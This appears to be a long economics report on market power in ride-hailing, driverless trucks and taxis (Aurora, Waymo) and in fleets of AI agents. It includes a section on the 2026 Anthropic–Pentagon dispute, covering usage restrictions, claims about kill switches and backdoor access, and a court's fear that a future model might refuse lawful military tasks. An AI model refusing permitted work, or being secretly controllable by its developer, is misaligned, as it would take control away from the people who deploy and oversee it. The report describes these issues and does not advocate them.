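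### Why riders attract drivers, and drivers riders

A taxi driver looking for customers on the street has to see them, but a ride-hailing app lets a driver find a customer several streets away. *Investigating Taxi and Uber competition in New York City* (2020), which used Uber data from 2014, found that app drivers were better than street taxis at finding passengers in areas with few of them.

A ride-hailing app has a two-sided network effect, in which each group of users gains when the other grows. With more drivers, one is more likely to be near any given rider, so waits are shorter and more riders join. With more riders, drivers spend less time idle or driving unpaid to a pickup, so they earn more per hour, which attracts more drivers. If this continued without limit, the largest app would eventually have every driver and rider, which economists call tipping.

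But the gain from each extra driver shrinks. If n idle cars are scattered at random over a city of area A, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest car is about

d = ½ × √(A/n)

The table applies this to a city of 100 square kilometers in which cars travel at 20 kilometers an hour. Real streets are not straight, so actual trips take longer, but the pattern is the same.

| Idle cars | Average distance to the nearest | Pickup time |
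| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.5 km | 7 min 30 s |
| 25 | 1 km | 3 min |
| 100 | 500 m | 1 min 30 s |
| 400 | 250 m | 45 s |
| 1,600 | 125 m | 23 s |

A ride-hailing platform needs four times as many cars to halve a rider's wait. Going from 25 cars to 100 shortens the wait by a minute and a half, but going from 400 to 1,600 shortens it by only 22 seconds, which few people would notice.

This affects how many apps a city can support. If two apps split 400 idle cars equally, the average pickup takes 64 seconds, compared with 45 if one app had them all. A slightly lower fare could easily make up for that. If they split only four cars, the average pickup time rises from seven and a half minutes to more than ten and a half, and most riders would prefer a single app with all four.

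New York has well over the density of ride-hailing cars at which adding more shortens waits the most. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a study of ride-hailing companies, gives averages of 5,089 cars at work in the city, 187 passengers a minute and 16.3 minutes per trip. Counting each passenger as one trip, about 3,050 cars are carrying someone at any moment (187 × 16.3), which leaves about 2,040 waiting or on their way to a pickup. A competitor with a fifth as many cars in total could still offer short waits in the busy parts of the city.

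A small ride-hailing app may compete well downtown while the largest has the suburbs almost to itself. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (2021) used ride records from New York and Austin to look for areas with too few cars for the demand. It compared the rides leaving each area with the rides arriving, since a shortage of cars leaves some people who came by app unable to leave the same way. Supply leaned toward the busier areas, especially on the smaller platforms. The imbalance was much larger for New York's yellow taxis, which find most of their riders without an app.

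### Multi-homing, and what happened in different countries

The calculation above assumes that each driver works for one app, but many drivers keep two apps open and accept whichever ride comes first. Riders can also compare prices on both. Using more than one app in this way is called multi-homing. If all 400 drivers used both apps, a rider would be 250 meters from the nearest car on either one, and neither app would have an advantage in waiting times. But a robotaxi operator that owned its cars could keep them off competing apps.

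Apps can discourage multi-homing, for instance by paying a bonus to drivers who complete a certain number of trips in a week. A driver who divides forty trips between two apps might miss the bonus on both. Exclusive contracts have a stronger effect because they prevent drivers from using another app.

In the United States, Uber and its smaller competitor Lyft both survived the years of rapid growth. Uber collected $41 billion from passengers in 2018 and kept 22% as commission, while Lyft collected $8 billion and kept 26.8%, according to *Regulating TNCs*. Uber's total includes many countries where Lyft did not operate, so these figures are not market shares. They do show that a much smaller app could keep a larger part of each fare without losing all its drivers.

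Singapore turned out differently. In March 2018 Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab, its main competitor there, for a stake in Grab. Singapore's competition commission found that Grab then had about 80% of the market and that fares, after discounts, had risen by 10% to 15%. It fined the two companies a total of 13 million Singapore dollars and ordered Grab to let its drivers work for other apps. Gojek, an Indonesian company, started operating in Singapore before the end of 2018. Uber had made a similar deal in 2016, selling its Chinese business to Didi after an expensive price war.

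Network effects alone do not explain the difference between the two countries. Singapore is a dense city, so a second app should have little difficulty offering short pickup times. It lost its second large app because the two companies made a deal after both had lost money for years. Gojek's quick arrival suggests that the market still had room for a competitor, at least one that could afford the discounts needed to attract riders and drivers.

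### When does one firm win most of the market?

The number of firms a market can support depends on how large each one must be to keep its costs low, compared with total demand. If each firm needs 5% of the market, up to twenty can survive, but if each needs 40%, only two can. Growth in demand makes room for more firms unless the efficient size grows faster, as it did in container shipping. From 2006 to 2022, the capacity of the largest ship rose by 156% and container trade by 75%, so a line needed a share of world container trade about 46% larger to fill the largest ships. In ride-hailing, by contrast, a few hundred idle cars are enough to keep waits short in a fair-sized city, even if demand for rides grows.

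An exclusive input, which competitors need but cannot buy, gives its owner an advantage until they find a substitute. Competitors took only a few years to find substitutes for Kiva's robots. A terminal in the only deep harbor on a coast would be far harder to replace, and driving software that took a decade of road data to develop might be too.

Multi-homing helps only when the providers are independent of each other. Companies that ship goods used to split their cargo among several shipping lines so that one failure would not delay everything, but two lines in the same alliance may put all the containers on one ship. Similarly, if three vendors' agents all use one developer's model, renting from all three does not protect a company when that developer raises its prices.

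Switching costs matter even to customers who use one supplier at a time, because a supplier can raise its price by almost as much as it would cost them to leave. Rules that require different systems to work together can reduce switching costs, which otherwise depend mostly on how much equipment and training is specific to one supplier. A ride-hailing driver can change apps in a few seconds, but a warehouse designed around robots that carry whole shelving units may need a new layout before it can use another kind. A trucking company may have to refit its trucks with different sensors to change driving systems.

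## Who owns and who controls driverless trucks and taxis today?

By late 2026 driverless taxis were carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week in the United States, while driverless trucks were only beginning to move beyond trials. In the largest US fleet of driverless taxis and the leading fleet of driverless trucks, the company that develops the driving software also runs the vehicles. Under the subscriptions Aurora plans to introduce in 2027, its trucks would have different owners, but Aurora would still control their software.

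### Driverless trucks

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. By the end of June 2026, its system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles, with no collisions that the company blamed on the system, according to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is a small total for long-haul trucking. Each truck Aurora runs for the carrier Werner is on course to drive more than 225,000 miles a year, so two of them could match that total in a year.

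At the end of July Aurora had about 25 trucks operating. Only a handful were its new model, built on a tractor from the manufacturer International, and it was phasing out its older Peterbilt trucks. Peterbilt's parent company, Paccar, does not run Aurora's fleet but was able to limit how Aurora used it. A couple of weeks after the 2025 launch, Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, Transport Topics reported in *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The observers do not drive, so Aurora counts these miles as driverless, but most of the 440,000 miles had a person in the cab. Paccar's chief executive said in July that the company was not yet ready to take drivers out. Aurora got around the restriction by buying International tractors and hiring an engineering firm, Roush, to fit its system to them.

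Aurora's network had grown to 12 routes by May, some of them still supervised, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). One route runs more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, much farther than one driver can legally go without a long rest. Aurora now adds routes more quickly. It approved driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised trips there.

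Aurora expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and more than 200 by the end of the year, about eight times its July fleet. Roush was aiming for a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

Kodiak, Aurora's closest US competitor, was still preparing for driverless long-haul service in September. It had finished 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run without a person aboard (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the onboard observer taking over, and Kodiak aimed to remove the observer by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). Kodiak already had driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas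 oilfields. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions owns those trucks.

Volvo plans to start driverless service in the first quarter of 2027 with its own factory-built trucks, running Aurora's software, and to have more than 300 of them by the end of that year. If Aurora and Volvo both meet their targets, customers will see two competing fleets with a total of 500 trucks, all driven by the same software. Aurora's lead could shrink, because Volvo also has an agreement with another developer, Waabi, and Daimler Truck has its own developer, Torc.

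In Europe, the Swedish company Einride runs electric trucks, some with drivers and some without. Einride (2026) reported that its contracted yearly revenue reached $167 million in November, up from $95 million at the end of June. These figures include trucks with drivers, so they are a poor measure of how much driverless freight the company carries.

Plans for driverless trucks have often failed. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of start-ups and research projects.

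### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is much further along. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion in new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would have required doubling its fleet in about ten weeks.

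The service was open to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The table uses Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, as reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

| Area | Vehicles | Service area in square miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
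| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Six other cities | Dozens each | 50 to 60 each |

California publishes the best data. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Ben Hubbard's analysis of figures from the state's utilities regulator in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its total at 50 million miles a quarter, so California probably accounts for about two-thirds of its driving.

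But 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider in the car, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo pays for these empty miles itself, whereas drivers bear most of that cost on an ordinary ride-hailing app. Waymo's remote staff also helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 206 miles.

Despite Waymo's lead, a rival with a smaller fleet could compete in the same city if its driving software worked as well as Waymo's. If a third of Waymo's 1,200 San Francisco cars are free at any moment, the nearest is about 2.2 minutes from a rider, by the formula for pickup times in ride-hailing. A rival with 300 cars spread over the same area, and the same share free, would have a wait of about 4.4 minutes, which many riders would accept for a lower fare.

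Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using its own cars with an employee in each. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised that private owners will be able to add their Teslas to the network. Thousands of people might then own the taxis while Tesla ran all the software. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a former manager in Tesla's testing program has sued the company in Houston, alleging severe understaffing.

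Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Zoox designs both the vehicle and the software, so it depends even less on outside companies than Waymo does.

The largest operators outside the United States are Chinese. Baidu reported that its service, Apollo Go, gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo gave 4.08 million in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, but because the figures are a year apart, they do not show which company is larger now. Baidu and another Chinese developer, WeRide, have agreed to offer rides abroad through Uber.

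### Three business models

In the simplest model, the developer runs the fleet. A passenger books through Waymo's app, and Waymo sets the fare, sends one of its cars and has staff help the car if it gets stuck. Aurora's current truck service is similar. A customer gives Aurora a load, and Aurora holds the operating license, controls the truck and carries the insurance, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Aurora aims to earn more than $2 a mile from this service.

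In the second model, a carrier buys a truck with the driving system installed. The carrier finds the freight, charges the shipper and manages the truck, and it pays the developer a subscription for the driving. Aurora aims to charge at least $0.85 a mile for this. It expects current customers to start moving to subscriptions in 2027, although it could keep running as many as 500 trucks itself if necessary, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

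The third model adds a ride-hailing platform. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber. Under a deal the companies announced in 2024, Uber handles cleaning, repairs and depots, while Waymo remains responsible for the driving system. These two cities have at least 500 of Waymo's cars, or about 13% of its fleet at the time of Bloomberg's count.

| Power | Developer runs the fleet | Carrier owns the truck | Platform sends the trips |
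| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update the software | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Stop a vehicle | Developer | Developer through the software, carrier by taking the truck out of service | Developer through the software, platform only by sending no more trips |
| See the data | Developer | Developer sees driving data, carrier sees loads and whatever else the contract provides | Developer sees driving data, platform sees bookings and payments |
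| Set the price | Developer | Developer sets the subscription, carrier sets the freight rate | Platform sets the fare, and the two negotiate how to divide it |

A carrier might negotiate for a copy of its trucks' driving data or for notice before an update. A right to refuse updates would be much harder to get, because the developer has to show that the version on the road is safe.

The best-known test of the second model involves Hirschbach, a refrigerated carrier with more than 3,000 trucks. In April 2026 Aurora announced that Hirschbach planned to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system, with deliveries to start in 2027. The deal was a non-binding memorandum, though news reports often call it an agreement to buy the trucks. The companies expected to sign binding contracts later that year.

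The 500 million driverless miles in the announcement work out to a million miles per truck, the distance for which Aurora designed its current hardware. At $0.85 a mile, the subscriptions would bring Aurora $425 million, which fits the "hundreds of millions" it expects. If each driverless truck covered twice the distance of an ordinary one, as Aurora hopes, 500 of them would cover at least a quarter of Hirschbach's miles.

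Aurora and Trucking Dive both say subscribers will own and control their trucks. This is true of the truck as property, since Hirschbach could choose its routes, lend it to another division or sell it. But Hirschbach could not keep the truck driving itself if Aurora ended the subscription, and switching to another developer could mean a refit.

The balance of power between Uber and Waymo depends on which could more easily do without the other. Uber has the passengers, but Waymo already runs its own app in most of its cities. Waymo could also withdraw hundreds of cars from Uber in a day, whereas a driver who leaves takes away only one. Uber's agreements with several other developers give it some protection.

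### What does a driverless mile cost?

Running a truck cost an average of $2.26 a mile, according to FleetOwner in 2025. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* puts the cost of a human driver at roughly $1.00 a mile, and applying McKinsey's 42% labor share to the $2.26 gives $0.95. If a carrier simply replaced a driver at $1.00 with Aurora's system at $0.85, it would save 15 cents a mile, or about 7% of its total cost.

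The savings would be larger if the truck also drove farther. A human driver has to rest, and Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) claims that its system could more than double a truck's revenue on long routes. Suppose that $0.40 of the $2.26 goes to truck payments. These are the same each month however far the truck goes, so doubling the mileage would halve them to $0.20 a mile.

| Cost per mile | Human driver | Aurora's system |
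| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | $1.00 | $0.85 |
| Truck payments | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Fuel, repairs, insurance and other costs | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| Total | $2.26 | $1.91 |

The saving is now 35 cents a mile, and more than half of it comes from using the truck more. This estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out the higher purchase price of a driverless truck and the cost of paying someone to refuel and inspect it. A truck that drives twice as far each year also wears out sooner. The carrier needs enough freight to keep it moving day and night, which is easier for a company with many customers.

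At Aurora's target price, the carrier pays only about 15% less for driving, compared with the 90% reduction McKinsey thought possible, because most of what it used to pay the driver now goes to the developer.

### One software supplier or several

A carrier keeps more of the saving if it can choose between competing developers. Suppose it charges shippers $2.30 a mile and has a margin of 4 cents with a human driver, so its costs are $2.26. The driverless truck in the example above costs $1.06 a mile before the subscription, so a developer with no competitors could charge almost $1.20 a mile and still be cheaper than a human driver. If several developers competed and their own costs were $0.50 a mile, the subscription price might fall close to $0.50.

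| Price of the driving system | Carrier's total cost | Margin at the old freight rate | Freight rate if competition cuts the margin back to $0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.20, one supplier | $2.26 | $0.04 | $2.30 |
| $0.85, Aurora's target | $1.91 | $0.39 | $1.95 |
| $0.50, several suppliers | $1.56 | $0.74 | $1.60 |

The third column shows why a carrier might want to be the first to adopt driverless trucks. While most of its competitors still employ drivers, freight rates stay high and the carrier keeps the whole saving. But trucking is easy to enter, and once other carriers have the same system, they will cut their rates to win business. In the long run, the carrier earns about 4 cents a mile in every row. Competition among developers mostly determines whether the gains go to the developer or to shippers.

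Cheap driving software could also be harder on owner-operators than expensive software. Schabas and Goodall estimate that an owner-operator who has paid off a truck can run it for less than 80 cents a mile before wages. That leaves about $1.50 a mile to live on at a freight rate of $2.30, but 80 cents at a rate of $1.60. That 80 cents is only 12 cents less than owner-operators were getting in the weak freight market of May 2025, so many might carry on until they needed a new truck.

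The US trucking market seems large enough for several developers. Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, or about $840 million at a yearly rate. If half of its $0.85-per-mile subscription fee were available for research, Aurora would need about 8,800 trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, to cover that spending. That is about 0.4% of the 2.1 million tractors in the United States.

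Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, had accumulated $5.4 billion in losses by March 2026, and its revenue in the following quarter was $2 million. A new developer would have to raise a similar amount before it had much to sell, and Aurora could lower its price in the meantime. Deals with truck makers may also hold back competitors, which will have fewer trucks on which to offer their software if most new trucks leave the factory with one developer's sensors fitted.

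### Have small carriers disappeared?

FreightWaves forecast in 2017 that driverless trucks would put small carriers out of business, and McKinsey expected the largest fleets to benefit most. Neither prediction has been properly tested yet. If Aurora reaches 200 trucks, they would be about one in every 10,500 US tractors. The number of one-truck carriers rose until 2023, but that was before Aurora's first commercial driverless run, so the rise neither supports nor contradicts the predictions.

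The early customers suggest that large companies are adopting driverless trucks first, as large manufacturers did with robots. They include Werner, Schneider, FedEx and McLane, a big supplier to restaurants. Some newer customers, such as Charger Logistics and Value Truck, are less well known, but they are also established carriers rather than drivers with one truck.

In 2024 Aurora started a program with Uber Freight, a freight broker, to offer driverless trucking capacity to carriers of all sizes, according to Aurora (2024). A small carrier could use the program to take on more loads without buying a driverless truck. It would then be reselling Aurora's service, and would depend on Aurora for the price and on Uber Freight for access.

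Early evidence on fueling and inspections is better for small carriers than McKinsey expected. Aurora is testing whether ordinary truck-stop employees can refuel its trucks, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, argues that the industry can use existing truck stops and avoid the construction that robotaxis need. If he is right, large fleets will gain less from having their own depots. But the evidence comes from pilots run by a company that wants to sell trucks, and a stop that can refuel a driverless truck may not be able to repair its sensors.

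Small carriers may also find work that driverless trucks don't do. Hirschbach plans to use driverless trucks on long routes and keep its drivers for shorter ones that get them home each day. Small carriers could likewise concentrate on local work, though more of them would then compete for it.

### California's permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

California was one of the last big states that barred driverless trucks. It had allowed robotaxis for years but kept heavy self-driving trucks off its public roads until it adopted new rules in 2026. In August, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test these trucks. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

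Under California's permits, testing starts with a driver in the cab. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, still called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation", as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. Aurora's route from Texas stops at Phoenix, and freight going on to the ports of Los Angeles still needs a human driver. If the Teamsters' challenge to the rules succeeds, Kodiak and Aurora could both lose access to California, regardless of who owns the trucks.

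The permits also show that regulators expect the software developers to be in control, since the DMV gave them to the two developers and not to the carriers whose freight the trucks would haul. If the state suspended a developer's permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, every carrier using that developer's software in California could have to stop its driverless trucks at once. A crash involving one company's truck could therefore idle the trucks of another carrier with a perfect record.

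Congress may replace some of the state rules. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62–2 for a transportation bill that includes a national framework for autonomous trucks. Among other things, the bill would let a stopped driverless truck use warning lights on its cab. Current rules call for warning devices on the road, which someone has to place by hand.

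## Who controls fleets of software agents: developers, platforms or the firms that use them?

A carrier that subscribes to Aurora's driving software would still own its trucks, but a company with a fleet of software agents usually rents the computers, the model and the agent platform. It owns mostly information: its data, the instructions it gives the agents and whatever logs the platform lets it keep. This puts developers in a strong position, but a large customer can also do a developer serious harm. In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed the models of Anthropic, a leading developer, from its systems after a dispute over how the military could use them.

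### How a company runs its agents

Suppose an insurer wants 300 agents to handle small claims. An employee writes their instructions on an agent platform: check each claim against the customer's policy, pay valid claims, and pass anything unusual to a person. The platform gives the agents access to the claims database and permission to approve payments of up to $500. When a claim arrives, the platform sends it to the model along with the instructions. The model returns a next step, such as a request to look up the policy. The platform checks that the agent has permission, looks up the policy and sends the result to the model, which returns another step.

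The 300 agents are in effect one model processing 300 streams of requests, and it can act only through the platform. The insurer can stop all payments by withdrawing a single permission. But every step needs a reply from the model, so the whole fleet stops if the developer closes the insurer's account.

How much power the developer has depends on where the model runs.

| | Developer or cloud company hosts the model | Closed model on the customer's isolated system | Open-weight model on the deployer's computers |
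| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the model | Developer | Developer, through new versions that the customer can test first | Deployer |
| Who can cut it off | Developer or cloud company, at once | Developer, only by ending the contract or withholding new versions | Nobody outside the company |
| Who can see the agents' work | Deployer, and the developer and platform as far as contracts allow | Customer | Deployer |
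| What the deployer keeps if it leaves | Data, instructions, exported logs | Data, instructions, logs | Data, instructions, logs and the model |

Different models respond differently to the same instructions, so an insurer that switched to another developer's model would have to retest its agents before trusting them with payments.

Other companies can also restrict what a fleet does. An agent is of little use without access to databases and other software. Cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions control this access, and Sharp and colleagues describe them as gatekeepers. Even a company that runs its own open-weight model cannot make a bank accept payment orders from its agents.

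### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, is an example of a closed model on a customer's isolated system. The Department of Defense had used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

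In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's whole workforce. The department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department.

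On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department or its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that he had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security.

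Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a security risk under two laws. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the department could not replace Claude immediately, it also expected Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes.

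The financial damage to Anthropic is hard to measure. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it covered only work done directly under defense contracts. Anthropic later put its lost business at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company made both statements during a lawsuit, but they could both be true, since customers may well have left even where the designation did not apply to them.

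Much of the legal argument was about whether Anthropic could interfere with models the military was already using. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written that Anthropic could alter the models and might make them stop working. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see its models once the Pentagon deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

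The appeals court in Washington nevertheless ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot rely on models that are never updated. The majority concluded that the department had reason to fear Anthropic would design a future Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

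On this reasoning, a developer that has no access to a deployed model still has power over any customer that needs the next one. Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models the department now uses, have the same power. But the department now has several suppliers, and they know what may happen if they refuse its terms. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. She argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a contractor enforces openly.

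A federal judge in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic in August on the designation under the other, narrower law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. By November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it likely to agree.

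The replacement of Claude is also rare evidence of how hard it is to switch models. The 180 days ended in early September. On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, the department finished only around the start of October because Claude was part of so many systems. The technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude, told an interviewer that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir, a defense contractor, has little reason to complain about its customer's decision, but nobody has reported a serious failure.

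An ordinary company would have less bargaining power than the department. The insurer in the example cannot blacklist its supplier or threaten to compel it by law. A developer that hosts the insurer's model can also stop the agents the same day, whereas the department kept a working model for the seven months it needed to switch.

### How large are the fleets, and who supplies them?

Defense officials have also given unusually detailed figures on how many agents their staff have created. The department had about 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). By September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 used it almost every day. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a sponsored page by Google on Defense One, puts the number of agents at more than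 half a million, with 40,000 created in the first week.

These counts need some caution. Google sells the tool that people used to make the agents. The counts also include any agent that someone created and never opened again. Half a million agents would be about one for every three or four users, so many are probably small helpers that one person set up for one task. Access also seems to have been uneven, since the department was training sailors to build agents in July, but an official told Vincent in September that he could not build any. The number of users is uncertain too. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than the total another official had given two days earlier.

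Research systems coordinate their agents much more closely. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites one in which more than a thousand agents work together and another that manages tens of thousands of tasks at once.

Market shares are harder to establish than fleet sizes. The AI Agent Index found that nearly all of its 30 products rely on three families of models, but it counted products, not sales. General cloud computing figures are a poor guide to who hosts agents because they also include websites, storage and other services. When an insurer pays HubSpot for an agent and HubSpot pays OpenAI for the model, the same work brings in revenue for both the agent platform and the model developer. OpenAI also competes with HubSpot by selling its own agents. The evidence suggests that the supply of models is concentrated, but it is not enough to calculate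 a precise HHI for models, hosting or agent platforms.

A single customer can change its mix of suppliers quickly. GenAI.mil started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In its classified systems, by contrast, the department had relied on a single model. Michael later called this a mistake and said he would have thought so even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

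### The case for a few suppliers

Only a few large technology companies can afford to train a leading model, as Sharp and colleagues observe. This cost is fixed, so the developer with the most customers spends the least on training per task, though it must pay again whenever its model becomes outdated.

A larger customer base also makes it worthwhile to build a better model. Li and colleagues found that going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. A developer with few customers would therefore stop improving its model sooner than one that could spread the cost over a whole economy. The same finding implies that smaller developers can come fairly close to the leader for a small part of its budget. They would lose mainly the customers for whom the last few errors matter most, such as hospitals.

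Computing capacity is scarce as well as expensive. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that neither his department nor the industry had enough for all the AI they were adding to their products. A new developer may therefore struggle to serve a large fleet even with a good model. A cloud company that also develops models could give its own models priority for the capacity it has.

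Sharp and colleagues, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, say the data feedback loop may also favor a dominant firm. But a developer gains from the loop only if it can see the data. Anthropic had no direct view of the military's work with Claude Gov, so it presumably learned little from that work. Banks and hospitals that insist on similar terms would also weaken the advantage, at least for the kinds of work they do.

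### Open weights, prices and switching

Open-weight models limit how much developers of closed models can charge. If a company can run a nearly equivalent open-weight model for 20 cents a task, it will not pay a dollar for a closed one unless the closed model is much better or easier to use. A small firm without the computers and engineers to run an open-weight model may still benefit, because several cloud companies can host it and compete on price.

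Price competition is strongest where several models are good enough. Sharp and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep an advantage in quality, but think a cheaper tier may be good enough for most basic agents. Stanley wants his department to cut running costs by choosing models of the right size for each job. A buyer that does this will split the contract between a cheap supplier for simple paperwork and an expensive one for hard problems.

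Customers also seem to find the leading models fairly interchangeable. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision to replace Claude, so this is weak evidence on which model is best. Still, three suppliers were able to take over the work. Stone (2026) also reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defense AI start-ups.

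The Pentagon's seven months suggest that competition protects customers better when they negotiate a new contract than in an emergency. A large customer would have time to leave a supplier that planned to double its prices next year, but if the prices doubled overnight, it could end up paying them for months unless its contract prevented the increase. HubSpot's customers cannot change models without also changing platforms, because every HubSpot agent runs on OpenAI's models.

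### Is it enough to have more agents?

Competition among suppliers determines what agents cost, but companies may still differ greatly in what they can do with them. Sharp and colleagues divide these differences into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether a person or firm can use an agent at all. An agent may be illegal or unsold in some countries, and customers elsewhere may lack the money or skill to use it. The official who could not build agents on GenAI.mil paid for Claude at home, where he estimated he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. This is one person's guess, but it shows how large the gap can be for someone who has the skill and lacks only the access.

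An agent's quality includes its underlying model's intelligence, its speed and reliability, the tools it can use and its disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most. Good tools can make up for a weaker model. For example, a mediocre agent with access to the claims database will settle more claims than a brilliant one without it. The best disposition depends on the work, since an aggressive agent may negotiate well but annoy customers who call with a complaint.

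Quantity is the number of agents a customer can run. In routine work, extra agents are useful only as long as there is work for them. If an agent costs $1 per claim and saves $4, an insurer with a million claims saves a net $3 million and one with ten thousand saves a net $30,000. The larger insurer runs more agents, but its cost per claim is no lower. Size becomes an advantage if the supplier gives discounts for large orders. Sharp and colleagues also consider that suppliers might charge more for very large groups of agents, which small organisations then could not afford.

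For a hard problem, many agents can try at once. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and has an independent 10% chance of success. It is worth adding another agent as long as it raises the expected gain by at least $100. With n agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Value of a solution | Most profitable number of agents | Cost | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
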